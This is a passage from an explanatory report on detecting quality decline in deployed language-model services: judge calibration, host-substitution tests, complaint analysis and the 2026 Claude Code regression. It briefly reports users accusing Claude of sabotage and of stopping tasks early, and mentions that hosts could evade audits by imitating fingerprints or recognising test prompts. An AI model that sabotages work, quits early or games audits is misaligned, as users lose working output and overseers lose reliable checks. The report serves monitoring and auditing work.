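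The judge is still the more practical choice for the overall figure. At 4 seconds per verdict, it needs 29 hours of computing to grade 26,300 answers, and the company can split that work among many parallel calls. A person grading 7,560 answers at three minutes each would need 378 hours.

The company can also solve the equation for b, which gives

b = (r − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1).

A reported 16.5% then becomes the true 9.28%. Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges and measures the two error rates on answers that people have labelled. The estimator corrects the bias but not the noise, so the company still needs the larger sample, and a little more because the error rates are estimates. Zhang and colleagues point out that no calculation can recover the true rate from a gate that always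 reports zero failures, like the one at the coffee brand.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that a judge's error rates may differ between the two systems being compared. The out-of-date index could easily cause this if the judge checks each answer against the help pages that the assistant retrieved. An answer that faithfully follows an old page looks correct, so the judge flags the extra bad answers only as often as it flags good ones, 10% of the time. It then reports 0.8 × 8% + 0.1 × 92% = 15.6%, which is the normal figure, and a larger sample would not reveal the fault. The judge has to check answers against the current pages, even when the assistant used old ones.

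People can also label a small sample while the judge labels a very large one, and comparing their labels on the answers they share gives a correction for the judge's average. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested such a method on a question-answering model that began to receive harder questions partway through. Adding a judge's labels to the few human ones triggered the alarm sooner, and more accurate judges gave tighter estimates. With the support assistant's mediocre judge, the best possible weighting would cut the human labels needed in each period only from 7,560 to about 5,400.

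### Checking a hosted model against a reference

If the accounting company rents its model from another firm, it can't inspect the weights or the serving software. He, Wen and colleagues compared hosts of Llama 3.3 70B and found that they differed widely. Willison (2025) reported in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had also found surprising differences between hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

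Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out a test that needs nothing but the model's text. The customer sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. Because of random sampling, even two identical copies give different answers. The test therefore counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or text fragment, and calculates

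D = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the host's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

If both sets come from the same model, D is close to zero. The test repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates D to estimate how large it can get by chance.

In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as rounded weights and hidden watermarks, but it was much weaker at detecting 16-bit rounding. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (a particular model at a particular host) from nine companies, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those produced by Meta's published Llama weights. Together.ai's endpoints passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together.ai and state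 that no audited company saw the work before publication.

A customer whose test detects a difference still has to find out whether the answers are worse. On a coding task, the distance between two hosts' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores.

A far more sensitive test is possible when the host returns the model's token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x", requested one token of output, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages over many of them. It detected changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues and $332 for a small fixed benchmark.

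Over more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints, the method flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with published weights. Nobody confirmed them. The researchers asked four hosts, but two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned probabilities.

Several of the same researchers have since found a way around that limit (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). They look for prompts on which the two most likely next fragments are almost exactly tied, such as "can" and "cannot", each with a probability of 0.41. With random sampling switched off, tiny numerical differences between requests determine which fragment the model outputs, so both turn up. After even a slight change to the model, usually only one of them appears.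 Five such prompts, sent three times each, are enough for a check.

Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a public changelog, which recorded that Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different 14-billion-weight model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year. In a later search, the method found usable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints.

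All of these tests are weaker if the host changes only part of the traffic. If 4% of requests go to a substitute model, there is a 54% chance that none of 15 test requests will reach it. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a study that found output-based checks unreliable against rounded weights and partial substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) addresses partial substitution by estimating how much each answer reveals about the model behind it, then calculating how many answers an audit needs. It also cites work that trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. A dishonest host could use the same method, or could recognise test prompts and handle them differently.

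Stronger guarantees need the host's help. Sampling gets its randomness from a starting number called a seed. *DiFR* (2025) explains that if the customer runs the same model with the same seed, almost every fragment of the output should match, which leaves the host far less room to hide a change. But the customer needs a copy of the model, so this method doesn't work for closed models.

### The Kimi K2 checks

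Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models and publishes their weights, says in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that Kimi K2 performs inconsistently across the vendors that host it, and that customers have no easy way to check this. Its verifier sends a fixed set of prompts to a vendor. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, it then compares the vendor's tool calls, and the reason each reply ended, with those from Moonshot's own service.

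An engineer ran this check on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, and published the results in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. On about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service had made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. The vLLM copy made only 218 valid ones, and the engineer traced this to three faults in the software around the model:

- vLLM discarded a setting that the model's files hadn't declared openly. The prompt therefore lacked the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model carried on the conversation as plain text.
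- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the model's template printed the code for that list into the prompt.
- The program that reads tool calls expected an exact format for their labels and threw away valid calls whose labels differed slightly.

After the repairs, 3,997 of 4,000 requests (99.9%) completed. The counts from the broken first run, which lost more than four-fifths of its tool calls, also add up to 3,997, so an operator watching only completed requests would have seen no difference between the two runs.

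The post reports 1,007 valid calls after the repairs in its table but 971 in its text. More than 300 calls were still invalid, including some to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents calls to tools that weren't offered by restricting what the model can write.

Moonshot sells access to its own service, so it benefits when competing hosts look unreliable. In this case, though, its engineers made part of the repair to Moonshot's own published files. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes Moonshot's later suite of six checks, including a long mathematics test meant to expose memory bugs and rounding damage that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, which is reasonable before a release but too slow for an hourly check. A customer could run one of the lightweight change detectors continuously and run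 the full suite only when it detects a change.

### Testing the measure itself

Every one of these measurements can also fail silently. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports that 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents were flagged by neither monitoring nor evaluation. Bajaj selected the incidents from sources such as court documents and company postmortems, so the figure doesn't estimate how common silent failures are in general.

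An LLM judge's scoring can change when its underlying model is updated. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient. The newer Gemma was stricter on a specially built test set, but the effect was unclear on ordinary proposals. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which changed 59% of the selection when the researchers picked the top 30%. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so a person skimming its explanations would not have noticed the problem. The same model's scores did not bunch together in this way when it reviewed code.

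A much smaller shift could hide the support assistant's fault. If an update lowers the judge's false-flag rate from 10% to 9% just as the index stops updating, the judge flags 0.8 × 9.28% + 0.09 × 90.72% = 15.6% of answers as bad, the same share as before the fault.

*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled answers and having the judge rescore them regularly. Because the answers stay the same, any shift in their scores must come from the judge. Zhang and Yang suggest an audit of about 200 calls before switching versions, to decide whether to recalibrate the new judge, rescore old items with it, or reject it. That audit would catch a collapse like Mistral's. But among 200 typical answers, a fall in the false-flag rate from 10% to 9% changes only about two verdicts, so the company would need thousands of labelled answers to catch the one-point shift that hides its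 fault.

Test questions, by contrast, go out of date if nobody changes them. Suppose the company wrote its answer key in February and the "cancel" button moved in March. The faulty index copy now passes the test, and the 24 healthy copies fail it. But a team that renews its questions loses the fixed comparison, so it needs both a frozen set for checking the judge and a current one for checking the service. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes reviewers who relabel about 300 items a week, with extra weight on new content, and add them to the benchmark. At least three people rate the items, so the team can check whether the judge's scores fall outside the normal range of disagreement between people. The scores stayed within that range throughout the large-scale test described in the paper.

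A check may also run without checking anything. Wu's agent had 827 automatic checks by June 2026. The program that ran them read each check's code from one field in a settings file, but 67 checks had their code in a differently named field. For months, the program ran an empty string for those 67, which raised no error, and recorded a pass. A separate bug omitted crashed checks from the summary, so the daily audit could report that every rule held when some checks hadn't run.

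Wu found the 67 empty checks through fault injection, a practice Wu calls sabotage validation. Before relying on a new check, Wu introduces the fault it is meant to catch and confirms that the check fails. One new check didn't fail, and the investigation led to the misnamed field. The practice also exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text. Wu's LLM judge also needed testing. It found real problems in the agent's output, but it also reported that a message had been cut off when it hadn't.

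Sabotaging a system to test a check shows only that the check catches faults its author thought of. Wu reviewed 15 past incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them. In 12 cases, nobody had considered that kind of fault. For 13 of the 15 incidents, checks added afterwards would have blocked at least half of the faults in the same class.

Even after a check has passed its sabotage test, a lack of alarms is hard to interpret. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), which appears to continue Wu's work, describes an automatic observer that flagged nothing in its first 12 days of live use. Following rules they had fixed in advance, the researchers reported no precision because there were no alarms to assess. The service may have been healthy, or the observer may have been missing faults.

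The accounting company could tell these apart by mixing 50 answers that people have already marked as bad into the judge's queue each day. A judge that catches 80% of bad answers should flag about 40 of them, and the count will rarely fall below 32 by chance. If it falls to zero, the judge may have stopped running or its results may no longer reach the chart. The company has to leave the planted answers out of the quality figure, or they would lower it from 92% to about 84%.

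## Reading complaints and lost trust

The support assistant's 5,000 users together read all 100,000 of its daily answers, which no grading team could do. Patil claims that users mostly don't report the faults they notice, and that mistrust builds up among them before anyone files a ticket. If they reported what they noticed, the company would hear about most faults within hours. The complaints that do arrive often contradict each other, and some reflect a change in what users expect.

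### Why doubt comes before a ticket

Suppose the user with the paid invoice follows the assistant's directions and finds no "cancel" button where it should be. After a crash, she could have pasted an error code into a ticket, but here she can report only a fluent answer that didn't work. Users often can't show that the assistant used to be better, either. In *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, a Hacker News discussion from April 2026, one developer said that Claude Code deletes its session logs after 20 days unless the user changes a setting. Most people who suspected a decline therefore had only their memories of how it used to perform.

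A single bad answer looks like bad luck or a bad prompt, and on an ordinary day it usually is. One person in the discussion found Claude unusually "dumb" for two or three weeks and blamed either their own raised expectations or the context they gave it. Another complained on Reddit for days, and people there mocked them or blamed their usage.

Reporting a problem takes effort and seldom helps the person who does it. In *Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases* (1977), a survey of American households, Best and Andreasen found that people complained about fewer than half of the problems they noticed with their purchases. Reporting is easier in chat products, often just a click on a thumbs-down button, but many users give their feedback in the conversation instead. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend read a sample of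 chats and found explicit feedback, such as a correction, in up to 30% of them. A company that counts only tickets and clicks misses this feedback.

Users who lose trust in an AI system can easily leave or double-check its answers without complaining. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, chose it less often than people who hadn't, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to advice they believed came from a person. Both results would fit if trust starts high and falls once people see errors. Neither paper studied a chat assistant that people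 use daily and already know to be wrong sometimes, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

Comments in the Hacker News discussion fit this pattern. One subscriber wrote that an inconsistent model is worse than a bad one, because every answer needs an exhausting review, and expected to cancel. Another had cancelled two weeks earlier. In a copy of the discussion that includes later replies, a user commented under a post by bcherny (Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code). The user says they learned of a change to the default effort setting only after output quality collapsed, which cost them about a day's work.

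These people all spoke up eventually, so their comments can't show how many others left silently. The order of events at Anthropic is also evidence against a strong version of Patil's claim. Complaints followed soon after the effort change of 4 March, and Anthropic began investigating early that month, though it had trouble at first distinguishing the complaints from "normal variation in user feedback". But Claude Code's users are programmers with a public bug tracker, and they are probably much more willing to report a problem than someone trying to cancel an invoice.

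### Why the reports contradict each other

If the index fault affects all users evenly, each user's bad answers rise from 1.6 to about 1.9 a day. A user who kept a tally for 30 days would count about 56 bad answers instead of the usual 48. Chance alone typically moves that count by about 7, so even a user this diligent couldn't tell that anything was wrong.

If the fault always hits the same 200 users, their bad answers rise to 8 a day and the other 4,800 users see no change. An affected user might ask on a forum whether anyone else has noticed. If ten random users reply, there is a 66% chance that all ten are unaffected (0.96¹⁰). In that case, they will truthfully say the assistant works fine for them, and some will suggest writing better prompts.

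Complaint totals can show the support team that something has changed, but not whom it affects. Suppose users report one bad answer in 100, which produces 80 reports on an ordinary day. Chance typically moves that number by about 9, and either version of the fault adds about 13, so a single day's total is weak evidence. Over a week, the fault adds about 90 reports to the usual 560, while chance typically moves the total by only about 24, so the company could detect the change. If it also recorded which index copy served each person, the concentrated version would be obvious, because a group that normally sends three reports a day would be sending 16.

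At that reporting rate, 57% of the 200 affected users would not have filed a report after a week, although each would have received 56 bad answers. These users would lose trust in the system well before they reported a problem.

A single angry report isn't strong evidence of a fault. By chance alone, about three users a week in a healthy service of this size would have a day with 8 or more bad answers out of 20. The company should ask such a user how the next day went, because someone who was only unlucky will rarely have two days like that in a row.

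The reports about Claude Code disagreed in much the same way. Several people in the Hacker News discussion had noticed no decline, and some credited their habit of splitting work into small, well-specified tasks. That may have helped, but Anthropic's later account suggests that some of them may not have been affected. The default effort setting didn't affect anyone who had chosen a higher one, and the caching bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Commenters also cited an independent performance tracker that listed Claude Code's status as "Nominal" on 6 April, when two of the three problems later confirmed by Anthropic were active.

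### The 6,852 sessions

The best-documented complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. In early April 2026 she wrote in Anthropic's GitHub bug tracker for Claude Code that Claude had "regressed to the point it cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". She dated the decline to February, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*.

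The analysis behind Laurenzo's complaint, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, containing 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning. The files came from the developer Ben Vanik, who had Claude analyse them and write the report. Laurenzo says in TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, but the figures describe only Vanik's work.

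| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the model hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible reversals ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Times the user interrupted, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The report attributes the decline in quality to the model thinking less. Early in March, Claude Code stopped storing readable reasoning in its logs, so the analysis estimated the reasoning's length from a coded signature attached to each block. The lengths of the signature and the reasoning had a correlation of 0.971 in the 7,146 blocks that had both. By this estimate, the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters to 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March. The report argues that with so little room to plan, the model takes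 the easiest next step, so it edits without reading, stops early or asks permission to continue. The report also claims that the decline "correlates precisely" with the hiding of the reasoning.

The report's own figures contradict that last claim. Files read per edit had dropped to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before any reasoning was hidden. The baseline is weak too. The ratio was 21.8 in the first, partial week of data and 6.3 in the next, so it evidently varies a lot with the work. The good period contains only about 1,160 edits, against nearly 15,000 in the degraded one. Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at once in February to five to ten or more across ten projects in March, and his requests to the model rose 80-fold. The report attributes part of that increase to the larger workload and part to wasted retries.

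The most quoted result is the weakest. Vanik wrote a script, called a stop hook, that detected phrases such as "good stopping point" and forced the model to continue. According to the report, it fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But Vanik built the script in response to this behaviour and added each phrase after an incident, so the earlier zero is weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. The report's daily counts add up to 176 and its counts by category to 149, rather than 173, which suggests that nobody checked the text Claude had written.

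Even so, the logs are better evidence than most complaints, because the number of files read per edit measures what the software did, regardless of the user's mood. The report proposes that Anthropic monitor stop-hook violations across its users as an early warning of a decline. The accounting company could similarly count user messages like "that's not what I asked".

### The reply and the postmortem

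Cherny thanked Laurenzo for the analysis but, as VentureBeat reported, disputed its main conclusion. He said that the setting that hid the reasoning affected only the display, and that text missing from the logs had probably skewed the analysis. He also said that Opus 4.6 had introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason, on 9 February, and that the default effort had dropped to medium in early March.

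The first point doesn't account for the estimated drop in late February, when the reasoning was still visible. The effort change came too late to cause it, which leaves adaptive thinking. Later the same day, Cherny read five transcripts from another user, whose sessions had all run at high effort. He wrote on Hacker News that the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, and that the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated. One user reported that this made a huge difference, but the user who had supplied the transcripts still got poor results.

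In its postmortem of 23 April, Anthropic confirmed part of the complaint. Claude Code had become worse, partly because of the lower effort. The caching bug began on 26 March and overlaps with the last week of Vanik's logs. In the last part of the logs, from 24 March, his interruptions had doubled again to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls. The third change, the length limit, came after the logs ended.

The postmortem doesn't support the idea that hiding the reasoning caused the decline, and it names no fault before 4 March, so the February decline remains unexplained. It also doesn't mention adaptive thinking. The report's author wrote on Hacker News that he had set effort to the maximum and turned adaptive thinking off. If he did so throughout, neither change in Cherny's reply explains his results. He suspected that Anthropic was rationing thinking when its servers were busy, but his own data gave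 this mixed support. After the change, the estimated reasoning was 17.7% shorter outside working hours than during them, although it was shortest in the early evening.

### Cancellations and the charge of dismissal

By mid-April the complaints had become a public protest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had set effort to maximum and still found Claude Code sloppy and prone to repeating mistakes. According to the blog rentierdigital, which relays a report in The Register, Laurenzo's team had moved to another vendor.

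Users were also angry about how Anthropic had responded. Someone had closed Laurenzo's GitHub issue after Cherny's reply, and commenters asked why it stayed closed when he was now describing a possible problem with adaptive thinking. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Several users said it had "gaslit" them. Muratcan Koylan of Sully.ai objected that people had made users question the quality of their own work. Anthropic denied being opaque, saying its postmortem documented the causes in full.

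The charge seems partly fair. Cherny had disclosed two real changes and told users how to reverse them. But Anthropic's initial failure to reproduce the problems was weak evidence that nothing was wrong, since its tests had already missed the bug. A better reply would have said that Anthropic could not yet explain the reports. The company later said it was able to find and fix the faults because people sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

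Nobody has published a count of the cancellations, and Anthropic's growth would have made them hard to see. Nolan reports that the company's annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, more than triple the level at the end of 2025. A company that gains thousands of users a day can lose hundreds of its most demanding ones without its user count falling.

Other figures from the protest are hard to use. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but Nolan's article doesn't explain the measurement. The article also cites tests by the security company Veracode as a sign of decline. In those tests, Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, but the older Opus 4.1 did so in 51% and Sonnet 4.5 in 50%. Claude's rates were worse than those of OpenAI's models, at about 30%, but they hardly changed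 between versions.

### When the users change

A week before the postmortem, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported another theory, that people noticed the flaws more as they got used to what had once felt magical. The postmortem showed that this wasn't the whole explanation. But one Hacker News user who searched his logs found that his messages from the past week contained 2.1 times as many expletives as those from the three weeks before. He concluded, "Either the model has degraded, or my patience has," and his data were consistent with both explanations.

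The strongest evidence that users have lost patience comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). The paper uses records from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the left one, the right one, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't affect it.

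Of 1,795,852 blind votes between May 2023 and August 2024, they kept the 1,260,967 in which both models were frozen. A frozen model is either a dated version that its maker promises not to change, such as gpt-4-0613, or one whose weights the maker has published. They describe a vote with two quantities: the quality q of each answer as the voter sees it, and the quality r that the voter demands. A voter rejects both answers if

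max(q₁, q₂) < r.

If the models stay the same and rejections rise, either voters demand more (r is higher), or they notice more flaws (q is lower), or something outside the voter has made the answers worse. The main calculation was a regression,

share of "both are bad" = α + β × months since May 2023,

in which each of the 2,231 pairs of models has its own starting level α. A pair of weak models therefore gets a high α, and β measures only how verdicts on the same pair changed.

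The share of votes rejecting both answers rose by an estimated 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), against an average share of 17.1%. Voters had judged 14 pairs of models at least 50 times in both 2023 and 2024. The share rose in every one of these pairs, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%. The site's models improved a lot over the period, and one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6% of all votes) as at the start (19.4%).

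Rankings stayed stable in 2024 even as rejections rose. Between January and August, rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner had a trend of 0.00, with a standard error of 0.13. The evidence for stable rankings is limited to 2024, because that share fell at first in 2023, when there were few votes. If voters had merely become careless, the stronger model's share should have drifted towards one half.

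Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested other explanations:

| Possible cause | Test | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | Adjust for language, code, mathematics and seven kinds of difficulty | 1.63 |
| Harder questions | Only easy English questions without follow-ups | 1.30 |
| Hosts changed how they ran the models | Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Hosts changed how they ran the models | Only models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
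| Changes to the website | Compare votes only between one change to the page and the next | 1.03 |
| Different voters | Follow the same voter over time | 1.90 |

The last row matters most for complaints because an influx of fussier new voters couldn't produce it. Voters who arrived later were also harsher, with each month adding 1.25 points to the chance that they rejected the same pair on their first recorded vote. Seeing a strong model in one round did not make voters harsher in the next, so their standards seem to have risen slowly rather than in reaction to the latest impressive answer.

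The main doubt is whether the trend arose because people gradually asked harder questions. The stable ranking can't rule this out, because harder questions would make both models fail more often while the better one still usually won. The adjustments for difficulty help, but the records contain no text, so the researchers couldn't compare verdicts on identical questions. They estimate that unrecorded features of the questions would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain away the trend. That figure depends on an assumption about how much a complete set of features could explain, and it falls to 2.7 under a more generous assumption.

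Another limit is that a "voter" is a network address, which several people may share. Most of the votes (92%) are from 2024, and a typical vote came from a pair that stayed on the site for only about two months. Among the few pairs that lasted at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month. People who visit a site to compare models may also follow AI more closely than most, and so raise their standards faster.

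The data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards rose at the same pace in 2026. Short anonymous comparisons also don't show how a programmer judges a tool after months of work. At the old pace, rejections would have risen by about 3 points between early February and early April 2026. A rise of that size might make people swear more at Claude Code, but it can't explain why the software read fewer files before editing them.

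If the accounting company's human reviewers became stricter at the rate seen on Chatbot Arena, the share of answers they marked as bad would rise by 1.28 percentage points in about 23 days, as much as the full effect of the index fault.

### What a poll can't establish

In the autumn of 2026, Google faced the same accusation over Gemini. The technology site Android Authority asked its readers whether the assistant had become worse in recent months. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reported over 1,200 votes, more than 60% of them for "worse". Excluding the 5.6% who didn't use Gemini, the share was just under 65%. According to the Czech news site Volný, nearly a fifth had noticed no decline and 14.6% couldn't say.

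Readers chose whether to vote, and Walker (2026), in *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?*, had introduced the poll by calling Gemini's performance as a phone and car assistant "horrendous". Readers with a complaint had more reason to vote. If only one in five of the readers who use Gemini thought it had become worse, but those readers were 7.5 times as likely to vote as the rest, the poll would still show 65%. A larger sample would have the same bias.

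On 9 October, five days before the poll opened, Google removed the Pro models from its cheapest paid plan and the newer models from its free plan (Walker, 2026, *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well*). People on those plans could correctly answer that their Gemini had become worse even if every model worked exactly as before. The published totals don't separate them from people on the more expensive plans, whose access hadn't changed. Google also says, according to Volný, that Gemini can choose a model to suit the difficulty of a request and may move paying users to a lighter one once they reach certain limits.

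The autumn poll asked people to compare Gemini with their memory of it. In June, Android Authority had asked readers to choose between Gemini and ChatGPT, and 71.5% of more than 2,000 votes went to Gemini. Both results can be accurate, since people may prefer Gemini and still think it has declined, or different readers may have voted. Neither poll measured Gemini's quality, but the autumn one shows that many hundreds of readers were dissatisfied enough to say so, which is a good reason for Google to investigate.

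### Telling a real decline from higher expectations

A company can distinguish a loss of quality from stricter judging by having reviewers judge something that hasn't changed alongside the current product. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this on 18 frozen models, 17 of which had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift only from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted that from the verdicts on its own pairs. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

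The accounting company could keep a copy of the support assistant from a month when it worked well and send it a sample of each day's questions. Reviewers would then see both answers without knowing which version wrote which. If they became stricter by 1.71 points over a month, the share of answers they marked as bad would be:

| What happened | Frozen copy | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0% | 8.0% |
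| Reviewers became stricter | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| The index fault | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Both | 9.7% | 11.0% |

The gap between the columns measures the product's own decline. Reviewers should also say which of the two answers is better, because such comparisons held steady on Chatbot Arena in 2024 while absolute verdicts drifted. Detecting a small gap still takes thousands of graded answers.

The frozen copy must not share the component suspected of failing. If both versions search the same out-of-date index, both get worse together, and the company will wrongly conclude that its reviewers have become harder to please. The copy still needs current help pages, or it will give old directions and make the live version look better than it is. To check whether reviewers' standards have changed, the company can have them regrade saved answers from the good month, with the original questions and help pages,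 just as it would check an LLM judge against a fixed set of labelled answers.

The company should then compare the complaints with its record of releases. Expectations tend to rise gradually and for everyone, whereas a faulty release should cause a jump in complaints soon afterwards among the people who received it. The comparison is easier if each complaint includes the time, version and session identifier. Dates alone may not be enough to identify the cause. In Vanik's logs, the turning point was 8 March, four days after Anthropic lowered the default effort and in the middle of the week when Claude Code began hiding the reasoning. People who had already set effort to high by hand would have been affected only by the second change, so comparing their reports with everyone else's would have helped to separate the effects of the two.

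Complaints made before a story spreads are the most useful for detecting quality loss. Screenshots of Laurenzo's post went viral on X on 11 April, according to VentureBeat, a day after Anthropic had fixed the caching bug. Some people who complained after that had probably met a real fault, while others may have seen an ordinary bad answer differently because of the news. Daily reports would jump in mid-April even if quality had improved, so the company should check when each person first noticed the problem as well as when they reported it.

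## Tracing a reported decline to its cause

A company can have credible complaints and still not know what to repair. Someone at the accounting company has to trace the complaint of a user who couldn't find the "cancel" button to one copy of the help-page index, and then show that repairing the copy helps. Anthropic had to do this kind of tracing for its Claude models in the summer of 2025, when three bugs overlapped. OpenAI did it that autumn for Codex, its programming agent, and found no main cause.

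### The steps in order

Tracing a decline starts with dated examples that include the question, the full answer, the time and the session identifier, so that an engineer can look up the model version, server and index copy that handled each request. The model's own explanation is weak evidence. In November 2026 several users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, and one of them said that it admitted mistakes when challenged but didn't explain them. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* ("Claude makes up its own rules"), Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, answered that questioning the model proves nothing, because it nearly always apologises after a failed session, even when its decision was right.

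Engineers then group the examples by model, platform, time and component, and compare each group's share of complaints with its share of traffic. At the reporting rate assumed earlier, 200 users who always reach the faulty index copy send 4% of requests but 16 of the day's 93 reports, or 17%, which is over four times their share of traffic. Receiving half of all complaints from Windows users would not suggest a Windows problem if half of all users run Windows.

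The next job is to reproduce the fault on the product that customers use. If a fault shows itself in a share p of requests, the number of attempts that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

When the index fault hits 4% of requests at random, it causes an extra bad answer in 1.28% of all requests, so an engineer needs about 230 attempts to reproduce one. Those attempts will also produce about 19 ordinary bad answers, which the engineer can't easily tell apart from the one the fault caused. If the session identifier leads to the faulty copy, the engineer can send questions straight to it. Six attempts are then enough, because 40% of that copy's answers are bad.

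The engineers next check the change log, which should record changes to help pages, prompts, settings and how traffic is routed between servers, as well as code. They compare it with the date of the earliest confirmed example, because complaints often peak later. Even the correct date can lead them to the wrong change. The out-of-date index, for example, first gives bad answers in March, when the "cancel" button moves, but the fault began a month earlier.

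Once the engineers have a list of suspects, they undo one change at a time. This gets harder when faults overlap. If the support assistant had two separate faults, each as large as the index fault, bad answers would rise from 8% to 10.56%, and daily reports from 80 to about 106. Repairing one fault would bring the reports down to about 93, but chance alone typically makes two such days differ by 14. A team that watched the daily total might therefore decide the repair had done nothing and reverse it.

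Finally, the engineers rerun the questions that failed to confirm the repair. It also helps to put the fault back in a test copy of the system. If the bad answers return, the fault is a cause of the decline and not just a change that happened at the same time.

### Three bugs at once

Anthropic sells access to Claude through its own apps and API, and through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It runs the models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, wrote that he hadn't appreciated how much complexity this adds. If a close observer of these products hadn't appreciated this, ordinary users could hardly have sorted their complaints by chip.

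Users began to report worse answers in early August 2025. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and opened an investigation in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to these bugs:

| Bug | Began | Models | Where | What went wrong | Fix or rollback |
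|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | All three services, mostly Anthropic's own | Requests went to servers set up for another purpose | 4 September, complete by 18 September |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's API | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | 2 September |
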